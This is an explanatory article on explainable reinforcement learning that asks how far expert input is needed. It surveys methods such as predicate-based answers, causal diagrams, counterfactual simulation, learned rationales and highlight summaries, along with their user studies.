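# Can reinforcement learning agents be explained without experts?

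## How reinforcement learning agents are explained, and where experts come in

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It acts, receives a number as its reward and adjusts what it does next, without being given the right answers. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and video games, move robots, control traffic lights and recommend drug combinations for people with HIV. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that makes the behaviour of these agents understandable to people.

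Most XRL methods rely on an expert at some point. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* and concluded that most explanations were meant for experts, or at least took human work to produce. A very small game is enough to show how an agent works, which helps explain where the expert comes in.

### A game with six numbers

Take a robot in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Square 1 has a coin worth 4 points, and square 5 has a coin worth 10. The robot starts on square 2 and can step left or right. The game ends when it reaches a coin.

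The state is the agent's situation at one moment, as the agent receives it; here that is just the number of the square. The actions are "left" and "right". The reward is 4 or 10 for the step that reaches a coin and 0 for any other step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right".

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, stepping left from square 2 is worth 4, because the coin comes at once. Stepping right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, because the bigger coin comes two steps later, so the robot should go right. With γ at 0.5, stepping right would be worth only 2.5, and the robot should go left.

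The robot starts out knowing none of this. A common way to learn the values is Q-learning, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its rule as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state, and moves part of the way towards the new figure. The learning rate α sets how far. Suppose α is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The first time the robot steps from square 4 to square 5, its value for "right" on square 4 rises to 5. The next time it steps right from square 3, that value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, although no coin lies next to square 3. Value spreads backwards from the coin in this way until the numbers settle:

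| Square | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 |

In each row, the robot takes the action with the larger number. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) presents a table like this as the simple case of a readable agent, with few enough states and actions that a user can look up why the agent chose one action over another.

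The number 8.1 still combines all the points that follow the step to the right, without showing where they come from or when. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes a far larger example of this problem, from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In the one game it lost, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70% at move 79, but below 20% by move 141. Anyone watching could tell from these estimates that AlphaGo had misjudged the position, but not why.

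For most tasks there is no table to look at. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that plays Flappy Bird, a game about flying a bird between pipes, from images of 80 by 80 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^6400 possible images, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Engineers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a large web of simple calculations that turns an image into a Q-value for each action, even for images it was not trained on. The policy is spread across thousands, millions or billions of numerical settings. No single setting stands for "pipe" or "too low", so printing them all out would explain nothing. Showing people the agent's rewards and penalties as raw numbers does not help much either. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) cites earlier work in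 which people faced with complex tasks found such figures overwhelming and unintuitive.

### One choice or a whole policy, before training or after

A local explanation covers a single choice. In the corridor, for example, the robot stepped right because the ten-point coin, even at a distance, outweighs the four-point coin beside it. A global explanation covers the whole policy, such as that the robot heads for the bigger coin from anywhere in the corridor. Either kind can be counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, or what would have had to differ for it to do so. For example, the robot would have gone left if the far coin had been worth less than about 5 points. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain a particular sequence of moves.

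Explanation methods are also usually divided by timing, a distinction that *TREX* (2026) restates. An intrinsic method builds the agent so that people can read its policy from the start, for instance as a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action), a set of rules or a short program. A post-hoc method leaves the neural network as it is and derives an explanation after training. Making a policy readable by design can reduce performance. Puiutta and Veith describe a simulated car race in which a neural network drove faster laps than a policy written as a program, though the program steered more smoothly, coped better with blocked sensors and did better on unfamiliar tracks. A post-hoc explanation avoids that sacrifice, but because it is separate from the network, it can be wrong about how the network works. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what actually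 drives the agent's choices.

### Who makes the explanation and who reads it

Explaining a reinforcement learning agent may require experts in two ways. They may be needed to make the explanation, by naming situations, mapping out causes, writing sentence templates or labelling data, or they may be needed to read it. A method can require experts for one of these and not the other. For example, a policy in the form of a program is readable by design, but only to people who can read programs, so whether it is interpretable depends on the reader as well as the method.

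In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) present a method that needs an expert to set it up but not to understand its explanations. They used StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, reduced to 4 actions and 9 state variables such as the number of workers. A person who knows the game draws a diagram of which variables affect which. The program then answers questions such as "Why not build barracks?" with a sentence about what the other action leads to. Towers reports that in a test with 120 people, those who received these explanations were the best at predicting what the agent would do next, but they did not trust it more.

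Hayes and Shah's 2017 method makes similar demands. Someone first lists yes-or-no descriptions of the robot's situation, such as "part detected" or "at delivery area", and the program fits them into fixed sentences. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) rates the method as suitable for people who are not AI experts because it answers in ordinary language. That is a reasonable guess, but Towers points out that Hayes and Shah ran no user survey to check it.

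Explanations that can be produced without an expert are also often hard for lay readers to understand. A program can produce a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the agent's input that most affect its choice, without any knowledge of the task. But a practitioner interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) had to explain how the maps worked every time end users saw them, and even users who knew such maps could not tell how the marked parts led to the decision. The system in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns its diagram of causes instead of having a person draw it. Experts who judged its explanations on a small strategy game found them useful for inspecting strategies, but this does not show whether a lay reader would.

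"Expert" covers two sorts of people. An RL expert knows how such agents are built and trained, and a domain expert knows the task the agent performs, such as driving, medicine or a game. A lay reader has no training in AI but may know the task, so a doctor can be both a domain expert and a lay reader. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why? Why not? When?*, tested a visual explanation tool on ten computer science students and three researchers in HIV and vaccinology. None of the thirteen was an RL expert, but the three researchers were domain experts for one of the agents, which recommended HIV drugs. Krajna and colleagues instead distinguish readers by their medical knowledge. They say a medical professional would want an explanation in medical concepts, while a patient would probably prefer general terms.

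These differences show up in which explanations people say they find useful. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), the 84 participants who reported little knowledge of machine learning rated explanations based on the robot's probability of success as much more useful than technical ones. Participants with more knowledge rated the two about equally. An explanation that satisfies its developers may therefore fail with non-experts without the developers noticing. However, people can rate an explanation as useful without having understood the agent.

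### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Puiutta and Veith criticized the field in 2020 for neglecting its non-expert users. Their definition of interpretability requires an explanation that these users can understand and that ultimately lets them predict what the model will do. Only 5 of the 13 methods they selected came with an evaluation of user satisfaction or usefulness.

Later surveys also found few user studies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has the same title as Saulières's later survey, found them in 12 of 49 papers, and Towers found them in 14 of 43. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 XRL papers, or 23%. The number of papers that compared their explanations with those of another XRL method was also 55. For most published methods, there is therefore no evidence that they help anyone or outperform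 another method. The surveyors chose their papers in different ways and the collections overlap, so the figures cannot show whether evaluation is getting better or worse.

Human evaluation may be even rarer in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, included one. This figure comes from a keyword search over a whole literature, so it isn't directly comparable to counts from a few dozen papers that a surveyor read one by one.

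The number of studies with lay readers must be smaller than the number of user studies. Towers describes one test on 31 students and another on 40 chess players of solid club strength. The chess test also shows why explanations need testing, since one that looks sensible can leave people worse off than having none. Players who saw no explanation solved 56.67% of the puzzles, while those who saw the important pieces marked by one of the older methods solved 24.60%. This is an objective measure because it tests what people can do with an explanation, not how they rate it. The 2022 survey also calls for objective measures, warning that people's belief in an explanation's usefulness does not make it useful.

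Researchers can test explanations on non-experts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 non-experts into four groups and measured how well each group understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars showing each type of expected reward did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

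Many tests also use very easy tasks. Towers counts 16 of his 43 papers that used toy tasks, such as navigating small grids or balancing a pole on a cart, though some of these also used harder ones. This matters for the question of experts because a person can name every situation in a corridor of five squares in a minute, but Krajna and colleagues note that in larger problems a list of such descriptions grows until the explanation stops making sense.

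### Why researchers want to do without experts

Towers gives practical reasons for leaving out domain knowledge, the facts about a task that a person supplies to make an explanation possible. Obtaining this knowledge takes time and money, the people who have it may not be available, and what they supply may contain errors or biases.

Experts' effort is needed again for every new task. Some methods train an agent to describe its input in named concepts before it acts, and earlier versions assumed that somebody would label those concepts throughout training. *LICORICE* (2024) presents a method that needs far fewer labels (at most 500 in three test environments and at most 5,000 in two more complex ones) with no loss of performance. This makes the labelling manageable, but people still have to do some of it. AI models that handle both images and text labelled the concepts well in some environments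 and imperfectly in others.

Errors and bias are harder to spot than costs. Towers warns that a hand-drawn diagram of causes may contain mistakes or leave causes out. Even a diagram that is right about the task can be misleading about the agent. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, had a program work out the causes in a StarCraft II task from the agent's own experience, and it found no link between the number of workers and the money in hand. Anyone who plays the game would have drawn that link, because workers bring in money, but the agent had built extra workers too seldom for the effect to appear in its data. An expert's diagram would have described the game better but hidden this gap in the agent's experience. Human judgement was still needed, though, because the game supplies hundreds of variables, too many for the program to search,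 and somebody has to narrow them down.

The people who read explanations and have the most at stake are often not experts. Krajna and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, which lets people ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions and contest them. But they also describe how a bank could refuse a customer on illegal grounds and still give a plausible explanation that fits everything the customer knows. A reader without the background to question an explanation may accept it. Another practitioner in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* had seen such users rely too much on the explanations, and thought this could be dangerous.

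Researchers have taken four approaches to explaining agents. Some have experts write down what they know about the task for others to read. Some show the agent's behaviour, for example in short videos, and let readers draw their own conclusions. Some restate the agent's value estimates in everyday terms, such as which rewards it expects and how soon. Others give the expert's work to language models. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses five of them to pick the right explanation tool for a question, run it and put the result into words. The approaches differ in whether lay readers understand the explanation, what is lost when no expert contributes, and whether the explanation is true of the agent.

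## The case for knowledge written by people

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* builds on cognitive science research showing that people understand events through causes, and explain what happened partly by comparing it with what could have happened instead. For example, a driver who has just changed lanes might explain that the car in front was slowing down. The paper also cites earlier research that found "why" and "why not" are the questions people most want a system to answer.

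An agent's input doesn't include names or causes. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, the agent receives a 16-by-16 grid with 27 numbers for each square, or 6,912 in all. The numbers record where each unit is and what it is doing, but none of them stands for "the enemy is preparing to attack". The agent doesn't need that phrase, because it learns from rewards alone. If readers want an explanation in those words, a person or a model trained on people's writing has to supply them.

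Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that no system can automatically explain agents to ordinary users without a step that turns raw data into meaningful features. Designers have to work out this step for each new task. If they are right, people still have to contribute, but they may be able to contribute much less. Explaining an agent involves naming things, identifying what causes what, and putting the result into sentences. Programs now do much of the work on causes and sentences, but naming has been harder to automate.

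### Answering questions from a list of descriptions

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets people who work beside a robot question it in ordinary language. The system works for robots that follow hand-written rules as well as for trained agents, and was built partly to help non-experts find faults.

Before anyone can ask a question, a person has to write a list of yes-or-no descriptions, called predicates. Each predicate needs wording, such as "a part is detected", and a small piece of code that checks whether it holds in a given state. The person also names the robot's actions and writes patterns for the questions and answers.

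Suppose a robot picks parts off a conveyor belt, and someone has written three predicates: "a part is detected", "the gripper is empty" and "a person is nearby". A co-worker asks, "When do you pick up?" The program then takes four steps:

1. It matches the question to a stored pattern, "When do you [action]?", and reads off the action.
2. It goes through the states it knows from the robot's past work and keeps those in which the robot picks something up.
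3. It checks the three predicates in each of these states and looks for the shortest logical expression that covers them and no others.
4. It puts that expression into a sentence pattern.

The third step does most of the work. Three predicates allow eight combinations, and suppose the robot picks up in only two of them. In both, a part is detected and the gripper is empty. In one a person is nearby, and in the other nobody is. Whether a person is nearby therefore makes no difference, and the predicate drops out:

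(part AND empty AND person) OR (part AND empty AND NOT person) = part AND empty

The answer is "I pick up when a part is detected and the gripper is empty." The program answers "Why didn't you pick up?" by comparing the robot's current state with the states in which it picks up a part. If the gripper is full, the program reports that difference.

If a co-worker who knows nothing about neural networks had assumed that the robot waits until people have moved away, they can see that the first answer includes no such condition. But the program can use only the predicates that somebody wrote. If the robot also reacts to the lighting and no predicate covers lighting, no answer will show it.

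Long lists cause a different problem because every new predicate doubles the number of combinations. Ten predicates allow 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million. The procedure that Hayes and Shah used to find the shortest expression needs exponentially more time and memory as the list grows.

### Summarizing a whole policy

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) kept the predicates but had the program do more with them. Their method, CAPS, first published in 2022, draws an agent's policy as a chart. Each circle is a group of similar states, and each arrow shows an action and the chance that it leads to another group.

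CAPS needs at most 500 recorded steps of the agent's behaviour to draw the chart. It sorts the states into groups automatically and chooses how many groups to show by weighing accuracy against the size of the chart. It uses the predicates only after that, to label the groups, so a badly chosen predicate can produce an unhelpful label but can't change the groups or the arrows.

CAPS also labels states more flexibly. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2017 method reports a predicate only if it holds in every matching state, so a single exception can remove it. CAPS reports a predicate if it holds in a large enough share of the states. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the older method produced no description for one group of states, and for another it reported only that the cart was moving left. For that second group, CAPS also described how the pole was leaning and where the cart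 was.

People don't always have to write much. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The list for this task had ten predicates, five for the car's position (such as "high up on the left slope") and five for its movement (such as "moving right slowly"). The writer also had to group predicates that cannot be true together, so that the program would join those in the same group with "or".

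Anyone who has watched the car could write these phrases, so Liu and colleagues ask the end user for them. But the researchers themselves turned the phrases into tests that a computer can run. They had to decide, for example, at what speed "slowly" becomes "quickly", and they admit that such words are subjective. CAPS does not need an RL expert to choose the words, but it still needs a programmer to connect them to the agent's data.

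In a test with 163 online workers, each worker saw a picture of the car, chose the matching group of states on a chart and then chose the agent's next action. With a CAPS chart, 70% got both right, compared with 16% for the better of two older kinds of chart (the paper's abstract gives 80% and 10%). Without any chart, 3% chose the right action, because the agent's moves in this task are often the opposite of what people expect. Neither older kind of chart had written labels, so the test cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of better grouping.

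CAPS can also answer some "what if" questions without people writing anything more. It makes the agent take a different action at an important moment, then estimates how many steps the task would take and how likely the agent would be to fail. Of 44 people who used this feature on Mountain Car, 21 became more confident that they understood the agent, 8 became less confident and 15 did not change.

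### Drawing a diagram of causes

Predicates only describe situations, whereas the hand-drawn diagram that Madumal's team used for StarCraft II shows how one thing leads to another. Its circles stand for the game's variables, such as the numbers of supply depots, barracks, army units, and destroyed enemy units and buildings. Each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, arrows labeled "train" run from depots and barracks to army units, because the agent needs both to train units.

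The person draws only the arrows that show what causes what. While the agent learns to play, the program uses the agent's experience to fit equations that estimate the strength of each effect. Madumal's team argue that it is much easier to write down the direction of a cause than to model the whole game, and that the data can be used to check the person's arrows. This is a good argument for human input, since the person needs to supply only a little knowledge and that knowledge can be tested.

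The team's worked example shows how the program reads off a "why not" answer. The agent has built a supply depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program first follows the arrows from each choice:

- supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed
- barracks → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

Building a depot and building barracks both lead to the same goal, so the goal cannot explain why the agent chose the depot. The program then uses its equations to estimate the conditions in which building barracks would have been the better action. In those conditions the agent would have three depots instead of one. No other figure in the example differs, so the answer is that the agent built a depot because it is more desirable to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

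This is short and easy to read, but it leaves out what a depot is for. StarCraft players know that depots raise the limit on the size of an army, but other readers have to guess. One possible improvement Puiutta and Veith list is to fit the explanations to readers with different levels of knowledge.

Madumal's team recruited 120 people online for their test and divided them equally into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those in the groups with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions and saw each answer next to a matching diagram. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

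| What the group received | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Answers from the diagram | 10.90 |
| Answers from a more detailed diagram | 10.20 |
| Statements about which quantity an action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

People given the simpler diagram of causes did significantly better than people given no explanation and people told only which quantity an action was likely to increase. The more detailed diagram had no significant advantage over either. The simpler diagram's benefit was modest. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, but the averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for that answer, so people with the simpler diagram predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with just over four for people with no explanation.

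People who said they had more experience of StarCraft II did not score higher. This gives some support to the case for human input, because it suggests that a person's knowledge of the game can help readers who don't share it. But the researchers say their reduced version may differ too much from the real game for experience to help.

The explanations did not significantly raise trust on any of the four measures, which were confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal's team suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, the explanations did not fail, because a good explanation of a weak player should not make people trust it.

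The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. With its simplest equations, it predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II, where the causes are clear, but only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. The robot's actions vary continuously instead of coming from a short list, and the method could not handle them accurately.

### Learning the arrows from replays

Programs can now learn the arrows in a causal graph, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* showed for StarCraft II. Its method also handles continuous actions, such as a walking robot's, but someone still has to choose the variables that describe the agent's surroundings before learning starts.

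Zhang and colleagues use a faster method of finding the arrows in CausalXRL. The program replays recorded games and, for each pair of variables, estimates how much one affects the change in the other while allowing for all the rest. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of its estimates fall on the same side of zero. One diagram covers the whole set of games, and another shows the strength of each effect at a particular moment. With 14 variables in a reduced version of MicroRTS, the program found the arrows in half a second, while two older methods took about 7 and 21 seconds.

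People still choose the variables. For MicroRTS, game experts proposed counting each type of unit, such as friendly long-range units or enemy barracks, and a simple program extracts these counts from the 6,912 numbers. Zhang and colleagues decided against letting a program find its own concepts because people would still have to group the results, throw some away and match the rest to something meaningful.

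The proposed procedure for complicated tasks needs several experts. Each expert watches recorded games and proposes variables, with a definition and a reason for each. The experts then debate their disagreements while watching the same clips, and vote. The resulting code has to agree with the experts' labels on held-out clips. A program now handles the arrows, but the procedure still takes more expert work than writing ten phrases about a car.

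The researchers also chose experts to evaluate the result. They recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games and an average of over 1,000 hours of play. They considered expertise more important than the number of participants because they wanted detailed comments. The tasks also required expertise, since participants had to watch a game, write down the causes they saw and compare them with the program's diagram.

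The experts also predicted what would happen next in a game. All eight of their answers were correct with CausalXRL's diagrams, compared with four of eight when they had importance scores for each feature and could look back at earlier moments. Zhang and colleagues present this as exploratory evidence, and eight answers per condition are too few to support a stronger claim.

One expert needed the experimenter's help to understand a diagram showing that having more long-range units reduced the number of heavy units, and vice versa. This loop represented a trade-off, because the agent can spend its resources on one type or the other. If a player with years of experience needed help, a lay reader probably would too.

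The loop also depends on how much evidence the researchers required before drawing an arrow. When they set a stricter requirement by widening the interval from 95% to 99%, both of the loop's arrows disappeared from the diagram of the whole set of games. Learning the arrows from data therefore doesn't remove human judgement entirely, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

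### Running the situation again

A program can do without a diagram if it can simulate what else could have happened. Gyevnar and colleagues took this approach with CEMA, which explains a self-driving car's decisions. They tested it on a planning program that searches through possible manoeuvres, not on a trained RL agent, but they expect it to work wherever a program can simulate the situation, including with trained policies.

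Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways in which the traffic could have developed from there. In some of these the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't. The program then looks for two kinds of reason:

- To find the purpose, it compares the average results with and without the lane change, such as the time to the destination, the acceleration and whether there was a collision. The largest difference becomes the reason, for example that changing lanes saves time.
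- To find the cause in the traffic, it checks which behaviour of the other vehicles best predicts the lane change, for example that the vehicle ahead is slower and braking.

Nobody has to tell the program in advance that a slow vehicle causes a lane change. It found the relevant causes even with 20 vehicles on the road, most of which had nothing to do with the decision. The reasons it gave in four driving situations also matched experts' explanations.

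CEMA still needs a list of features that people chose: whether a vehicle is speeding up or slowing down, whether it is faster or slower than the car, whether it stops, and which manoeuvre it is making. The researchers also translated each passenger's question into code by hand and used a standard program to turn the reasons into grammatical sentences. CEMA could not tell a passenger whether the car had reacted to a cyclist's hand signal, because the list has no feature for it.

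To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers asked 54 people to watch animations of the four situations and explain what the car did. Other participants rated these explanations, and the researchers kept the 25 best for each situation. Another 200 people then rated these and CEMA's explanations, mixed together, on a five-point scale.

CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 on average, 0.16 higher than the human ones, but the difference was not significant. Among the half of raters who did not know which explanations came from CEMA, its lead was 0.22, which was significant. People who had seen the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who had not, though trust remained low. Several participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, which explaining its current behaviour could not achieve.

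The people who wrote the competing explanations were members of the public, not engineers or driving instructors. Gyevnar and colleagues think experts' explanations would probably have been too complex for passengers, but they did not test this. The ratings also measure which explanations people prefer, not whether the explanations help them predict what the car will do. Even so, once people had chosen the features, a program could produce explanations that readers liked at least as much as the best ones written by other members of the public.

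### Recording what players say

In all of these methods, somebody decides in advance what is worth naming. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Automated Rationale Generation* by recording ordinary people as they explained their own play in Frogger. In this arcade game, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs.

After each move the game paused for ten seconds, a microphone came on and the player explained the move aloud. Software turned the speech into text, which the player could correct. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The researchers then trained a neural network, of a kind used to translate languages, to turn the state of the game and a move into a sentence. For example, for a move to the right, the network produced a sentence about avoiding cars to the left and in front. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues had already tried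 the idea in *Rationalization* (2017), but with partly artificial sentences.

No one had to list predicates or draw arrows for this. The players supplied the words for logs, trucks and danger, and they didn't need to know anything about AI. But they spent about 36 hours on one simple game, an average of 36 minutes each, and another game would need new recordings. A game without natural pauses would also need a different way to collect them, and Ehsan and colleagues leave open how much data a larger game would require. Mistakes can also get through to the network's sentences, some of which have "law" where "log" is clearly meant, probably because the speech software misheard the players.

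The researchers asked 128 people to rate three explanations for each of five moves. One came from the network, one was a random sentence from the recordings, and one was the recorded sentence that three researchers agreed was best. Participants rated how human and how understandable each explanation was, how well it justified the move, and how much confidence it gave them in the frog's ability. The network's sentences scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four measures, but the best human sentences scored highest overall.

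This shows that the network can produce sensible commentary, but it is a weak test of whether the method explains an agent. Random sentences are easy to beat, since many of them describe a different situation. The five moves also came from human players, not a trained agent. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the network's commentary does not necessarily reveal how an agent makes its decisions.

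In another test, 65 people compared two versions of the network, one given only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog and the other given the whole board. The second version wrote longer explanations that said more about what might happen next, and 48 people said it gave them more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the first. The frog made the same moves in both cases, so the wording alone made it seem more capable. The researchers had also found that an RL agent can learn to play Frogger well from a limited view of the board, so the more popular explanations could mention things such an agent never sees.

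## The case for showing the agent's own behaviour

A video of an agent at work avoids the problem with the Frogger commentary, because it can show only what the agent did. It also needs no vocabulary of predicates, since someone watching Mountain Car can see the car roll backwards before it climbs. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares such videos to the ones sports scouts make of players, except that a video of an agent should also include its failures.

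The difficulty is choosing what to show. A self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic, and people who have to watch all of it may give up or miss the few seconds that matter. Saulières lists 29 works that summarize policies, most by selecting short sequences of the agent's behaviour.

### Choosing the moments that matter

HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's program, selects clips by using the agent's own Q-values. It treats a state as important if the choice of action there makes a big difference to future reward:

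importance of a state = largest Q-value − smallest Q-value

The robot in the corridor has a choice on three squares:

| Square | Largest Q-value | Smallest Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

If there were room for only one clip, the program would select square 2, because a wrong step there ends the game with the smaller coin, while a wrong step on square 3 or 4 only delays reaching the bigger one. The program can detect this difference without being given a definition of a coin.

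In Amir and Amir's tests, the program ran 50 games and kept a running list of the five most important states. A new state replaced the lowest-scoring one on the list only if it scored higher. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, most of them before the important one, so that viewers could see how the situation arose.

The most important states are often very similar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase, and a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and holds a narrow escape from a ghost, with an importance of 90, and a chance to eat a power pellet, with an importance of 40. The agent then makes another narrow escape, with an importance of 80. The basic program would drop the power pellet and show two escapes. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state only with the most similar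 one in the summary. Since 80 is less than 90, it leaves the new escape out and keeps the power pellet. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity, but it can be as simple as the distance between two lists of numbers.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited online learned the rules, passed a quiz and watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden. They chose which agent should play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice. They picked the better agent significantly more often when they watched HIGHLIGHTS clips than when they watched random clips or the opening clips of a game. In a second test, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version for the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, but not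 significantly for the other pairs.

These are objective measures, and the participants needed to know only the rules of the game. But their confidence didn't reliably reflect how well they did. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

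The selection also depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. A poorly trained agent may assign similar Q-values to its actions at a dangerous moment, and the program will then skip a scene that any person would want to see. Clips also don't show how often a situation comes up, so viewers can give too much weight to a single event.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, found another weakness when they averaged the importance score over whole games. They collected games of Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, from throughout the agent's training. The five games with the highest average importance all ran to the 1,000-step limit, a sign that the craft was failing to land or wandering about. When the researchers multiplied each state's importance by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five games took 319 steps on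 average and earned 207 points instead of 117.

To explain why the agent took this path and not another, their program then takes the best game, forbids the agent's chosen action at each state in turn, and lets the agent carry on as usual from there. In Lunar Lander, every detour earned less than the original path. This is good evidence that the agent chose a good path, but a method that looks for successful games will tend to leave out the failures that Amir and Amir wanted people to see. Clifford and colleagues report no test on people.

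### Finding a similar moment in past play

A summary of a whole policy may not cover the moment a viewer wants to ask about. Towers developed a method for single moments, the Dataset Similarity Explanation, which shows what the agent did in similar situations in the past. It works in five steps:

1. It stores frames from the agent's past play, with the action the agent took in each. Towers stored 60,000 for his tests on Atari games, a set of 1970s and 1980s video games that researchers often use to train agents.
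2. It turns each frame into a vector, a short list of numbers, by reading the activity in one layer of the agent's neural network and compressing it.
3. It does the same for the frame in question and looks for the stored frame with the nearest vector.
4. It plays the next 50 frames from that point as a five-second clip.
5. It rules out every frame within 50 of the one it found, then searches again for a second clip.

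Suppose the frame in question has the vector (2, 3). Stored frame 100 has (2, 4), frame 101 has (2, 4.5) and frame 900 has (5, 7), so their distances are 1, 1.5 and 5. The first clip starts at frame 100. The second would start at frame 101 and look almost the same, but the last step rules out frames 50 to 150. The program therefore chooses frame 900, which may show a different way the game could go. Two clips are useful because chance affects both the game and the agent's behaviour.

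This method doesn't require anyone to name anything, and all the play it shows is real. But the viewer has to trust that the old moment and the new one are alike. The program compares frames by the activity they produce in the agent's network, and two frames that are close by that measure may not look alike to a person.

A fixed five-second clip also suits some situations better than others, because tasks differ in length. Making a cup of tea takes a few minutes, for example, while baking a cake takes much longer. Towers's Skill Explanation therefore divides past play into "skills", stretches of behaviour that seem to serve one purpose. An existing algorithm does this by grouping frames close together both in time and in the network's activity. The program works out which skill the current frame belongs to, finds a past example of that skill with a similar frame, and plays it. Because the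 clip can start before the matching frame, viewers may also see what led up to it.

The algorithm does not represent purpose, though, and Towers says that people impose the goals on the agent. Some of the skills it found lasted less than a second and others several minutes, so he limited the length of the clips. He also devised two checks on the groups. One scores two examples of a skill from 0 to 1 by the longest run of actions they share, allowing for small differences. The other tests whether the examples are similar in length. Towers then compared these clips with saliency maps in a survey of 26 students, and later asked 100 people to identify agents' goals from Dataset Similarity clips and other explanations.

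*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reduces a whole game to a row of still pictures, called an abstracted trajectory. A neural network learns to compress each game image into a few numbers and to rebuild the image from them. A second program groups images that have similar numbers and occur close together in time. The method takes the middle of each group, turns it back into a picture, and arranges the pictures in the order the agent reached them. Viewers can scroll along the row or look at the same pictures on a map, where similar situations lie close together.

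The researchers tried this on nine people with computer science backgrounds who were not RL experts. Participants watched an animation of an Atari game and had to find the matching game among six, shown either as full animations or as abstracted trajectories. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, but nine people are too few to show that they work equally well. Most participants preferred the pictures to the animations. Some found the map confusing, and one said that so many missing frames required "a mental leap" between pictures.

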